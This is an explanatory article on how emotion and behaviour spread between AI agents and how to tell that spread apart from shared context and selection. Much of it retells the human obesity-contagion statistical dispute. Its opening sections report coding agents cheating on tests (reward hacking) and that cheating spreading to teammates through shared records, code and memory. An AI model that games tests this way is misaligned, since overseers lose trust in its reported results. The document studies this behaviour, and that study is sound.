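# Contagion of Emotion and Behaviour Between AI Agents

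## What it means for behaviour to spread between AI agents

Contagion between AI agents occurs when one agent's state or behaviour causes a change in another's. Researchers have reported it for panic in simulated crowds, hostility in games and cheating in teams that write software. But agents can also behave alike without influencing each other, because they run on the same model, work on the same task, or were grouped together because they were already similar. Much of the difficulty in studying contagion is telling it apart from these cases, since the logs of a running system can look the same either way.

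### Agents and the channels between them

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text to follow it. An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, with instructions, tools and sometimes a memory. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". At each turn of the loop, the model writes something, such as a command to open a file or run a program, then receives the result as text and continues from there.

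At each step, a model can draw only on the weights fixed by its training and the text in its context window. The window has limited space, which holds the developer's instructions, the task, earlier exchanges and tool results. Long jobs exceed this limit, so agents often keep notes in a file outside the window and read them back later. An agent may also give part of a job to sub-agents, which have their own context windows and return only a short summary.

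One agent therefore influences another by getting something into its context window, and the second agent's weights need not change. In Vaid's (2026) experiments on cheating, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, every agent ran on a released model with fixed weights, but what the agents read changed what they did.

The most obvious channel is a message. In the agent teams of Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, each agent has a mailbox file where teammates leave messages for the software to deliver. The team also shares a task list. A shared record is a less direct channel. Vaid's teams had a file listing the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Behaviour can also spread through the work itself. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy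 in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, followed a habit of cheating on tests as it passed between agents through code, shared memory, and plans that one agent wrote in ordinary English and another carried out. Outside a single team, *Mind Viruses* (2026) lists chats, marketplaces and social networks built for AIs among the places where agents now meet.

Exposure means what an agent actually perceives of another agent's conduct. A channel does not guarantee exposure, since agents may never open the files it contains. Exposure can also occur without anyone having planned it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents with access to a memory store that no one had described to them as shared. In 215 runs, a listing showed some agent an entry that another agent had written, and in 213 of those runs an agent went on to read another's entry. That count shows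 access, but not whether reading the entry changed what the agent did next.

### Contagion as a comparison

Suppose agent A cheats on a programming test, and agent B sees this and cheats too. To call it contagion is to make a claim about something that did not happen: B facing the same task, with the same instructions, and no cheat from A in view. If B would have cheated anyway, nothing spread. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines contagion among people in the same way, as a contrast between two counterfactual outcomes. Write Y(1) for B's conduct if A has misbehaved and Y(0) for B's conduct if A has not, counting misbehaviour as 1 and proper conduct as 0. The contagion effect is then the average, over many cases, of

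Y(1) − Y(0).

In any single case, an observer can see how B behaves when A misbehaves or when A does not, but not both. Across many cases, an observer can use logs to calculate how often B misbehaved when A did, minus how often B misbehaved when A did not. If the two sets of cases differ in some other way that affects B, this difference is not the contagion effect, and it can be large even when the contagion effect is zero.

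Influence is harder to define in groups. Ogburn points out that if three friends all influence one another, asking what one would have done had a second behaved differently makes sense only if we also specify what the third was doing. The same is true of a team of agents. If C had already copied A's cheat and B could also see C's work, "B without A's cheat" is an incomplete description because it leaves open whether C still cheats.

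### Panic, hostility and permissiveness

People use the word contagion for the spread of different things. One is expressed affect, the emotion an agent reports or displays, with no claim that the agent feels anything. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) built a simulated crowd in which each agent perceives its neighbours' faces, voices and movements. A language model appraises the scene and returns target values for how pleasant and how aroused the agent's state is, along with a new expression for its neighbours to perceive. The program doesn't copy emotions from one agent to another, so panic can spread only through this loop of perception, appraisal and expression.

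Studies of contagion also measure an agent's attitude to others, such as hostility or willingness to cooperate. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) draws on scales for agreeableness, Machiavellianism and the desire to cooperate with other AIs, and applies them to agents that play games such as Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Another trait studied is permissiveness, an agent's readiness to treat a forbidden act as allowed. Vaid instructed coding agents not to cheat and measured how often they cheated anyway after seeing a teammate do so.

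Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. For example, panic in a crowd is a poor reason to expect a team of programmers to grow lax. But they may be linked. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) found patterns of internal activity in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions. Artificially strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model cheat more on programming tasks with impossible requirements, while strengthening the pattern for calm made it cheat less.

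The same researchers write that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything", but studying contagion doesn't require an answer to that question. A contagion effect is a relation between what A displayed and what B did afterwards, both of which are observable. A harder problem is that a model's displays don't fully reveal what is going on inside it. Strengthening desperation sometimes raised cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so an experimenter who counted only emotional language would miss the effect.

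### Shared context and selection

Shared context is anything that acts on several agents at once, such as a common model, prompt, task or event, and it can make them alike without any influence between them. In Ogburn's example with people, two students move to a neighbourhood where fast food restaurants then replace the gym and the grocery store. Both students gain weight, but neither causes the other's weight gain.

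For agents, a single sentence in their instructions can have the same effect as the restaurants. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced most of this to a line in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests. Agents working alone with that line cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. An outside observer who saw cheating across a team in the first round might well have called it contagious.

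These experiments also showed contagion. Among agents running on one model, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. Teammates' cheating played no part in the 44% rate, so only the increase of 52 percentage points is a contagion effect in Ogburn's sense.

Copies of one model are an extreme case of shared context because they have identical weights, so the same text gives each copy the same chances of each possible answer, and all copies share any quirks. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four copies to choose, without communicating, whether to take part in something. A group did best if a third of its members took part. Each prompt included an identifier, a long random string with no bearing on the choice. When all four copies saw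 the same identifier, 91% of the groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous, against the 19% and 22% that independent choices would give. The choices fitted a simple rule of treating the identifier as a number and taking part if it was low enough. With no identifier in the prompt, the GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance, so a common model and prompt were not enough without something in the prompt on which the copies could base their choices.

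Similarity that comes from a shared prompt is easy to mistake for a similarity between the models themselves. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models give remarkably similar answers to open-ended questions. The original work had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so the answers to the same prompt were naturally more alike. Some similarity remained under a fairer comparison, but much of the original similarity came from answering the same question.

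Selection, which sociologists call homophily, is the tendency of similar agents to become connected or to join the same group. In Ogburn's example, the students Pat and Lee become friends because injuries have stopped both of them running, and both put on weight over the following months. AI agents also select when they can choose whom to connect with. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined Chirper.ai, a social platform where every user is an AI agent, and found that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow accounts that were similar to their own at the time of connecting. In a work team, the operator may do the selecting, for example by putting agents with similar instructions on one project.

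These explanations can hold at the same time, as they do in ordinary products. Teammates in Claude Code can message each other freely, but they also load the same project instructions and, unless someone specifies otherwise, run on the same model as the agent that leads the team. A single event can also be both an influence and a shared cause. If B and C each read A's cheat in a shared record and copy it, A has influenced both, and B and C now resemble each other even though neither influenced the other.

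### A worked example: correlation with no communication

Suppose two agents, A and B, get the same task and neither can perceive anything the other does. Half the tasks are faulty, for example because a test demands a wrong answer. An agent misbehaves 60% of the time on a faulty task and 5% of the time on a sound one. Given the task, the two agents act independently.

Of 800 such pairs, 400 have a faulty task and 400 have a sound one. A misbehaves in 240 of the cases with a faulty task and 20 of those with a sound one. The table gives the number of cases in which B misbehaves, first when A does and then when A does not.

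| | Faulty task | Sound task | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misbehaved | 144 of 240 (60%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 145 of 260 (56%) |
| A did not | 96 of 160 (60%) | 19 of 380 (5%) | 115 of 540 (21%) |

In the last column, B is more than twice as likely to misbehave when its teammate A misbehaved. Yet within each type of task, A's conduct makes no difference to B's. The gap arises because A misbehaved mostly on faulty tasks. The task was faulty in 240 of the 260 cases where A misbehaved (92%), but in only 160 of the 540 cases where A did not (30%). An analyst who could not see which tasks were faulty would have only the last column, and could mistake the gap for contagion.

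The gap equals the variance of the misbehaviour rate across tasks divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. Here p is 0.325, and the rates of 0.60 and 0.05 each lie 0.275 away from it, so the variance is 0.275², or 0.0756. Dividing by 0.325 × 0.675 gives 0.345, the difference between 56% and 21% before rounding. If every task were equally tempting, the variance and the gap would both be zero. Engineers face the same problem when they run several separately written programs side by side in the hope that they will not all fail at once. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* discusses a model of this in which "everything depends upon a key variance term". The more difficulty varies from one demand to the next, the further the programs are from failing independently.

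The numbers in the example are invented but plausible. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a test of how readily models cheat, GPT-5 cheated 54.0% of the time on one set of impossible programming tasks, with no teammate to copy. Three of the imaginary agents would all misbehave on the same task 10.8% of the time, about three times the 3.4% expected if they acted independently. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured the equivalent correlation in real models. Separate copies of a model read the opening of a cooperative card game and inferred which signalling convention each player was using. Three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong about the same player 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence would predict. A statistical model that included only how hard each player was to read and how accurate each AI model was already predicted joint errors at 3.8 to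 11.2 times the independent rate, so most of the shared error came from the difficulty of the cases. The remainder was specific to the model and grew with accuracy. Teams that mixed different models lost this remainder but still shared the errors caused by difficulty.

### Why the distinction matters

The remedy for contagion is to cut the channel between the agents, while a shared cause requires repairing the prompt, the task or the model. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observation alone cannot in general separate selection from influence. They illustrate why the difference matters with two friends, Ian and Joey, who jump off a bridge. Restraining Joey helps to protect Ian if Ian jumped because of Joey's example, but not if both jumped because the bridge was collapsing. In the worked example,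 there is no channel between the agents, so isolating them would achieve nothing, whereas repairing the faulty tasks would reduce the misbehaviour of both from 32.5% to 5%.

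## The dispute over contagion in human social networks

Researchers argued about how to tell contagion from selection and shared context among people well before there were AI agents to study. The argument began with a claim about obesity and widened to what anyone can learn by observing people who are connected.

### The obesity study

Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, reported that obesity appears to pass from person to person. Their data came from the Framingham Heart Study, which began examining residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948 and later enrolled their children. To keep track of participants, the study's staff had recorded each person's relatives and at least one close friend. Christakis and Fowler used these records to reconstruct a network of 12,067 people, with weights from seven rounds of examinations between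 1971 and 2003, and analysed 5,124 of them in detail. The network included many relatives but only 3,604 friendships, about 0.7 per person analysed, and fewer than half of those people had any friend in it.

They first checked whether obese people clustered together. They kept the network fixed, randomly reassigned who was obese, and compared the result with the real pattern. People directly tied to someone obese were about 45% more likely to be obese than in the shuffled networks. The excess was about 20% at two steps and 10% at three, and it vanished at four. The researchers later called this pattern "three degrees of influence". The clustering could equally come from people choosing friends like themselves or from events that friends share.

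To separate these explanations they used logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of an outcome. Call the person under study B and the friend or relative A. The model was

log odds(B obese now) = α + β₁(A obese now) + β₂(A obese at the last examination) + β₃(B obese at the last examination) + terms for B's age, sex and education and for the examination.

The coefficient of interest is β₁, which was meant to show whether a change in A's obesity goes with a change in B's. The β₃ term was included to account for B's own lasting tendency to be obese. The β₂ term was meant to account for homophily, because if obese people befriend each other, A's earlier obesity should capture that. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. The figures for friends whom B had not named come from *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (Lyons,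 2010).

| A's relation to B | Increase in B's risk if A became obese | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, each named the other | 171% | 59% to 326% |
| Friend whom B named, but who did not name B | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| Friend who named B, but whom B did not name | 13% | −28% to 68% |
| Sibling | 40% | 21% to 60% |
| Spouse | 37% | 7% to 73% |
| Immediate neighbour | none found | |

The remaining explanation was shared events, such as the opening of a fast food restaurant. Christakis and Fowler argued against it using the direction of friendship. A restaurant should affect both friends equally, regardless of who named whom. Influence may be unequal, because people may copy those they look up to, and those are the people they name as friends. The association was strongest between mutual friends, weaker when a person had named the friend, and not statistically significant when only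 the friend had named the person. Distance was also evidence against shared events, since the association was as strong for friends and relatives in the farthest group, who lived 471 miles away on average, as for those close by.

### Acne, headaches and height

Researchers can test a method on a negative-control outcome, which the supposed cause should not be able to affect. If the method finds an effect, something else is producing it. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, ran the standard regression on three such outcomes. Their data came from Add Health, a long-running survey of American adolescents, and covered between 4,300 and 5,400 participants who had named a friend.

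A friend's acne went with 62% higher odds of acne, and a friend's headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches. A friend's height added about a fifth of itself to the participant's. Once the two economists adjusted for surroundings that friends share, all three effects shrank and lost statistical significance. Jens Hainmueller, writing in Harvard's *Is Height Contagious?* (2009), compared the exercise to a placebo test and took the results as a sign that confounding may have driven the earlier findings too. (A confounder is a third factor that produces an association between two things without either causing the other.)

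Two of the three results are consistent with no effect, because the intervals for acne (0.91 to 2.89) and headaches (0.93 to 2.33) include an odds ratio of 1. *Social Contagion Theory* (Christakis and Fowler, 2011) points this out and also questions whether the three outcomes were proper negative controls. The adolescents reported their own symptoms, and someone whose friend complains of headaches may find it easier to complain too. Friends may pass on acne treatments. Even height depends partly on diet and smoking before adulthood, and friends may share those habits.

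The objection about self-reports is fair, because a negative control is reliable only if the supposed cause cannot affect it. The objection is weaker for height, where the interval (0.15 to 0.26) is well above zero. If that estimate were influence, having a friend ten centimetres taller would add nearly two centimetres to a teenager's height. *Social Contagion Theory* offers no evidence that habits or boasting could have such a large effect. A more ordinary explanation is that the model handled growth badly. According to *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* (2016), the same economists later showed that ignoring how closely a person's height follows their own earlier height can also create false signs of influence.

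They had also reanalysed obesity itself in Add Health and rejected the claim that it spreads. Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, replied that three of the five versions of that analysis came close to the Framingham estimate. In the other two, the confidence interval included both zero and the Framingham figure, so the data could not rule out either. This reasoning was statistically sound, but it soon counted against Fowler and Christakis.

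### Lyons on the direction of friendship

Russell Lyons, a mathematician, made the same point about the 57% and the 13%. Each number lies inside the other's confidence interval, so the study cannot show that they differ. It is an error to conclude that two results differ because only one is statistically significant, and Lyons found this error in each of the four papers he examined, on obesity, smoking, happiness and loneliness.

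The evidence that Fowler and Christakis had offered from Add Health has the same weakness. The coefficient was 0.033 for a friend whom the participant had named and 0.002 for a friend who had named the participant, each with a standard error of 0.014. If the two estimates are independent, their difference of 0.031 has a standard error of about 0.020. The difference is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

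Christakis and Fowler replied that the intervals did overlap in most cases, but that the same order kept appearing for different outcomes and in two datasets. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that the order arose by chance, but it doesn't explain what produces the order.

Lyons also showed that the regression is inconsistent. Suppose B named A, and A named a third person, C. B's equation includes A's current obesity, so with everyone else's weight held fixed, the association between A's and B's obesity is β₁. A's equation includes C's current obesity but not B's, so under the same condition the association is zero. But an odds ratio is the same whichever person's obesity is treated as the outcome, so both equations can hold only if β₁ is zero, which would mean there is no contagion to estimate.

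Christakis and Fowler pointed to other models they had run, in which a change in A during one interval predicts a change in B during the next. These models gave less precise but typically similar estimates. They avoid the contradiction of A and B causing each other at the same moment, but they do not address homophily, which turned out to be the deeper problem.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski had described a related difficulty in 1993, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects: The Reflection Problem*. Suppose the hours a pupil exercises, y, depend on how keen the pupil is, x, on the average hours of the class, ȳ, and on the average keenness of the class, x̄:

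y = b·ȳ + c·x + d·x̄.

Here b is contagion, the effect of what classmates do. The coefficient d covers effects of what classmates are like, such as a school building a better gym for keen classes. Averaging over the class gives ȳ = (c + d)x̄ / (1 − b), and putting this back into the equation gives

y = c·x + [(bc + d) / (1 − b)]·x̄.

An analyst can estimate c and the quantity in square brackets, but not b and d separately. If both estimates equal 1, the data fit strong contagion with no effect of class composition (b = 0.5, d = 0) and no contagion at all (b = 0, d = 1) equally well. A group's average behaviour reflects its members, so it adds no information beyond their characteristics. Manski compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move together and asking which one moves the other.

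Shalizi and Thomas showed that network data are not enough to establish contagion, even though they can distinguish members of the same class who have different friends, and repeated surveys show whose behaviour changed first.

### From one person's past to another's future

Their argument uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. Take A and B again, and give each a lasting trait that nobody has measured, such as a taste for risk. A's trait affects A's behaviour, and B's trait affects B's. Both traits also affect whether the two become friends. Now leave out any influence of A on B. One route still connects A's earlier behaviour to B's later behaviour:

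A's earlier behaviour ← A's trait → friendship ← B's trait → B's later behaviour.

If A went bungee jumping last year, A probably likes risk. A's friend B probably likes risk too, which makes B more likely to jump this year. So A's jump predicts B's, even though it had no effect on B.

Friendship here is what statisticians call a collider, a common effect of two causes. In the population at large, A's trait is unrelated to B's, so the route is closed. Looking only at pairs of friends opens it, because friendship is evidence that the two are alike. A study of influence between friends has to restrict itself to such pairs.

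To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that half of all people like risk, and that people with the same taste are four times as likely to become friends as people with different tastes. Those who like risk jump 50% of the time and the others 10%. In pairs drawn at random, B jumps 30% of the time whether or not A jumped. Among friends, B jumps 38% of the time if A jumped and 27% if A did not. An analyst would report that having a friend who jumps raises the chance of jumping by more than 40%, even though friends don't influence each other in this example.

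The obvious remedies do not fully remove the bias. B's earlier behaviour is only a partial guide to B's trait, so adding it to the regression removes at best part of the bias. The same is true of A's earlier behaviour, which the obesity study used to control for homophily. Shalizi and Thomas found that it doesn't help to add a third person, let friendships change over time, or assume that every relationship is linear. It would help to measure either everything in the traits that affects behaviour or everything in them that affects friendship. Judging whether a study has done so requires knowledge of the subject, and no statistical test on the same data can settle it.

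Christakis and Fowler acknowledge in *Social Contagion Theory* that their model assumes "there is no unobserved homophily beyond that on the observable variables". They think this is close enough to true, and cite a simulation by Iwashyna and colleagues in which the regression reliably detected influence even when people chose friends based on a hidden trait. The simulation shows that the bias can be small under the settings its designers chose, but not whether those settings resemble the Framingham network.

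Selection can also occur when friendships end. *The “Unfriending” Problem* (Noel and Nyhan, 2010) simulated the regression from the obesity study and found that it can give misleading estimates when similar people are more likely to stay friends. Christakis and Fowler answered that Framingham friendships were too stable for this to matter much.

Contagion can also be mistaken for an effect of people's own traits. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who each had a fixed social type and tended to befriend others of the same type. Each person started with one of two options, chosen at random. The program then repeatedly picked one person, who nearly always copied a random friend's choice. Type had no effect on choice, but the two soon became correlated because each cluster of friends drifted towards one option. Within a single run, the direction of the correlation reversed. A survey taken partway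 through would have found that people of one type preferred one option, and someone would probably have attributed that preference to their type.

### Why one-way friendships do not rescue the inference

The argument from direction assumes that A is as similar to B as B is to A. Lyons showed how homophily alone can produce differences between kinds of friendship. For example, four people at positions 0, 3, 5 and 6 on a line, where distance represents how different they are, might each name the nearest other person as a friend. The person at 0 would name the one at 3, who would name the one at 5. The people at 5 and 6 would name each other.

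The mutual friends are one unit apart, closer than any other pair of friends. The person at 3 is two units from the friend she named and three from the one who named her. So a person's behaviour should most resemble that of a mutual friend, then that of a friend she named, then that of a friend who named her. This is the order found in the obesity study, but here it arises without anyone influencing anyone else. The same reasoning applies if the distances are geographic and the cause is a shared neighbourhood.

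This explains the strength of mutual friendships well. It explains one-way friendships less completely if a study pools all of them across a whole network. Each friendship then appears twice, once from either end, and the distance is the same both times, so something else must cause the difference between the two ends.

Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with a hidden trait that shaped their behaviour over time, and gave nobody any influence over anybody else. People tended to befriend those with similar traits, but when naming one friend they favoured acquaintances whose trait was near the middle of the range. The people who were named therefore differed systematically from those who named them, and because the trait's effect on behaviour was not linear, the two groups changed differently. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the friend a person named appeared to influence them more than a friend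 who named them did, where an unbiased test would give about half. The apparent influence was again strongest in mutual friendships.

Christakis and Fowler doubted that these conditions hold to any great extent in real life, and they may be right. But the argument from direction was appealing because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary. Shalizi and Thomas left open the possibility that someone could work out the largest asymmetry homophily can produce, in which case a larger one would be evidence of influence.

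### Shared surroundings and shared information

Ogburn treats shared environment as a separate confounder. In the causal graph, it adds an arrow from a common source to each person's behaviour. These arrows don't pass through anyone's traits, so an analyst who had measured every trait perfectly would still have to account for shared environment.

The usual way to adjust for shared surroundings is to compare people within the same community, as Cohen-Cole and Fletcher did. This works if the analyst knows which communities matter. School lists show which pupils share a school, but a shared environment need not be a place. Ogburn points out that friends tend to follow the same information and work in the same industries, which can make them alike even if they live at opposite ends of a country.

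The association that Christakis and Fowler found between friends did not fade with distance. Friends hundreds of miles apart don't eat at the same restaurants, so Christakis and Fowler could fairly say that local surroundings do not explain their result. But Lyons argued that friends who live far apart also rarely see each other, so such an association looks more like homophily than influence.

For happiness, loneliness and depression, by contrast, Christakis and Fowler found associations only between friends and siblings who lived within a few miles of each other. This could mean that moods need face-to-face contact to spread, or that people in the same place react to the same events. To distinguish between these explanations, they compared next-door neighbours with others living within 100 metres, and found an association only for those next door. A common cause would therefore have to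 be very local, such as thin walls or a shared noisy street.

Connected people also contain less information than their number suggests. In Ogburn's notation, n people whose outcomes each have variance σ² are worth only

n / (1 + b/σ²)

independent ones, where b is the total covariance between one person and everyone else, averaged over people. If each of 1,000 people has a correlation of 0.2 with ten others, b/σ² is 2 and the effective sample is 333. Confidence intervals that ignore this are too narrow. Lyons made a related complaint about the obesity study, whose method seemed to treat different people as independent while trying to measure how they depend on one another.

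### Matching, sensitivity and hidden locations

Several groups of researchers have tried to do better with observational data. The most direct approach is to measure many characteristics of each person. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, followed 27.4 million users of an instant messaging service as some of them adopted a new mobile application. They used 46 characteristics to estimate how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted it. Then they paired users who had such a friend with users who were equally likely to have one but didn't, and compared how many in each group went on to adopt the application.

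By this measure, earlier methods had overstated influence by 300% to 700%, and homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion. But Shalizi and Thomas point out that matching removes only the homophily that the 46 characteristics capture. If unmeasured similarities lead friends to make the same choices, even the matched estimate of influence is too high.

Sensitivity analysis accepts that something may be hidden and asks how strong it would have to be. Suppose a hidden trait multiplies a person's risk of obesity by g. Let it be present in a share p₁ of people whose friend became obese and a share p₀ of the others. With no influence at all, the first group's risk would exceed the second's by the factor

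[1 + (g − 1)p₁] / [1 + (g − 1)p₀].

If a hidden trait triples the risk and 25% of the second group have it, about 70% of the first group would need to have it to produce the whole 57% increase in the obesity study. Such a large difference between the groups seems unlikely. But the confidence interval for that result starts at 6%, and a share of only 30% would produce an increase that size. A hidden trait could therefore easily account for the result's statistical significance, but is less likely to explain the whole estimate. The 171% increase for mutual friends is harder to explain this way, because a trait with these values of g and p₀ could at most double the risk.

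VanderWeele (2011), in *Sensitivity analysis for contagion effects in social networks*, applied a formal sensitivity analysis to the published results. He judged the effects for obesity and for giving up smoking "reasonably robust", and those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. Hidden homophily and confounding could easily explain the effects for height, acne and headaches. This is the best defence of the original findings so far, and it considerably weakens the objection based on those three negative controls. The conclusions still depend on a judgement about how strong the influence of hidden traits is likely to be.

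Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012), in *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, derived a lower bound on the strength of influence instead of estimating its exact size. The bound holds whatever hidden traits people have. This is consistent with Shalizi and Thomas, who had shown that the size of the effect cannot be determined from the data and had suggested looking for bounds. If the lower bound is above zero, some influence must be present, but a bound of zero leaves the question open.

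Another approach is to infer the hidden traits from the network. If people befriend those like themselves, their friendships can be used to estimate their traits, just as the distances between towns can be used to draw a map. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, proved that under certain conditions an analyst can estimate each person's location on a map of these traits, control for it, and obtain an unbiased estimate of influence.

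The guarantee requires that the network grew from either distinct communities or positions in a continuous space, and that the influences on behaviour are additive. It applies to large networks, although the two researchers also give limits on the error in small ones. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extended the method to several networks at once and to nonlinear influence, and applied it to teachers who seek advice from one another. None of this work accounts for a common event that affects connected people for reasons unrelated to their community or position.

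### Borrowed randomness: genes and weather

Another strategy is to find what economists call an instrument, something that changes A's behaviour more or less at random and affects B only through that behaviour. *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily* describes how O'Malley and colleagues used genes as an instrument in 2014. A friend's genes affect the friend's weight, and friends don't pass genes to each other. The weakness of this approach is that people may choose friends who resemble them genetically.

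*Exercise contagion in a global social network* used weather, which people can't choose, as an instrument for running, with between 9.5 and 12 million observations. Rain or heat where A lives changes how much A runs, and the analysis then looks for a change in how much A's friend B, who lives elsewhere, runs. Two further checks, similar to negative controls, tested whether friends' future running affected a person's running today and whether people with no connection appeared to influence each other. Neither check showed an effect, as should be the case if the method is sound.

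Coviello and colleagues (2014), including Fowler and Christakis, did the same for emotion in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*. They took Facebook posts by millions of users in the 100 largest American cities between 2009 and 2012, and used software to count those containing positive or negative words. A rainy day raised the number of negative posts by 1.16% and lowered the number of positive ones by 1.19%. They then looked at those users' friends in cities where it was dry, and estimated that each additional negative post led to 1.29 more among a user's friends, and each additional positive post to 1.75 more.

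Friends cannot cause each other's rain, so homophily is a much less likely explanation here than in Framingham. But the design assumes that rain in one city affects people in another only through their friends' posts. A storm that makes the national news or forces someone to cancel a visit would violate that assumption. The multipliers are totals over all of a user's friends, so the effect on any one friend is small.

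### The Facebook feed experiment

An experiment that changes what people see needs none of these assumptions. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Control groups had a similar share of posts removed at random. The researchers assigned users to groups randomly, so neither homophily nor a shared event could explain a difference between the groups.

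The changes in what users wrote were tiny. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand. Users who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. With more than 120 million words in the sample, even effects this small were statistically significant. Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects add up across a population as large as Facebook's, which is true, but this is little evidence of what happened to any one user.

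Critics objected to how the study measured emotion. The software counted words from a list, so "not happy" scored as positive, and the psychologist John Grohol argued that such a tool doesn't suit posts of a sentence or two. Even a perfect count would have measured the emotion users expressed, not what they felt. Users might also have picked up their friends' vocabulary without any change of mood. The strongest evidence against this is that removing positive posts increased negative words, which copying would not do, but this was the smallest of the four effects.

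The ethical objections drew more attention. The researchers did not ask users whether they wished to take part, relying instead on the data policy that people accept when they open an account. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked, decided that its review board need not examine the project because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a chance to opt out. Few researchers could therefore repeat the study on people, although it has the cleanest design of any in this dispute.

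### What each side has established

Shalizi and Thomas showed that, without strong assumptions about hidden traits, a regression on observed friendships cannot show contagion, even with decades of repeated measurements. Knowing who named whom as a friend doesn't solve the problem. The 57% figure should therefore be read as an association. The critics did not show that obesity doesn't spread, and Lyons acknowledged that "the world may indeed work as C&F say".

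People do nevertheless influence each other, and other studies provide better evidence of this. Christakis and Fowler cite an experiment that assigned people at random to weight-loss programmes and found effects on their untreated spouses. They also cite their own laboratory games, in which the experimenters decided who met whom and cooperation spread to three degrees of separation. Balsa and Díaz (2018), in *Social interactions in health behaviors and conditions*, reviewed twenty years of economic research and found consistent evidence of peer effects on body weight, alcohol use and other outcomes, including in studies that assigned peers at random. These findings don't confirm the size of the Framingham estimates, or that obesity spreads to three degrees of separation.

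Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the observational estimates. Nine years after the original obesity article, *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* described the critiques of that work as "none convincing to the entire community". The disagreement lasted partly because nobody could rerun the Framingham study with different friendships, whereas an experimenter can rerun a study of AI agents with different connections between them.

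## Panic, joy and anger in simulated crowds

An experimenter can run a simulated crowd through the same scene twice and, in one run, prevent its members from seeing or hearing each other. Durupinar did this for one scene and found that most of the panic depended on what agents perceived of each other. In the other scenes, the agents could always perceive each other, so contagion is much harder to distinguish from the effects of a shared setting.

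### How an agent's mood changes

Each agent is a figure moving through a three-dimensional space, and a language model chooses its mood and outward behaviour. Nearly all the runs used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast and inexpensive model from Google. Each mood has two scores between −1 and 1, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated it is). Panic combines low valence with high arousal, while elation is high on both. Durupinar counted an agent as panicking whenever its valence was below 0 and arousal above 0.35, which includes moods that most people would call uneasy rather than panicked.

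The mood changes in a loop that repeats about every 3.5 seconds. First the program works out what the agent can perceive. Sight reaches 8 metres, and screams carry 20. A template turns this into a few sentences of English, including how many people nearby look fearful. The language model receives the description along with the agent's personality, situation, goal, current mood and six most recent memories. It returns a target valence and arousal, and picks a face, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving from fixed lists. The program then moves the mood halfway towards the target:

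new valence = 0.5 × old valence + 0.5 × target valence,

and does the same for arousal. Neighbours can perceive the new face, gesture, sound and movement when their own turn comes.

Older crowd models had no such step of interpretation. Their designers wrote a rule that transfers emotion directly, and some still do. In *Emotional Modulation in Swarm Decision Dynamics* (2026), when agent i influences agent j, j's valence v_j becomes

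v_j + γ(v_i − v_j),

so j moves a fixed fraction γ of the way towards i, whatever is happening around them. Contagion is certain unless γ is zero. Using language models does not by itself remove the assumption. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a general social simulator, has an emotional contagion scenario whose set-up includes the assumption that emotions can spread through social interaction, so finding that they spread would be no surprise.

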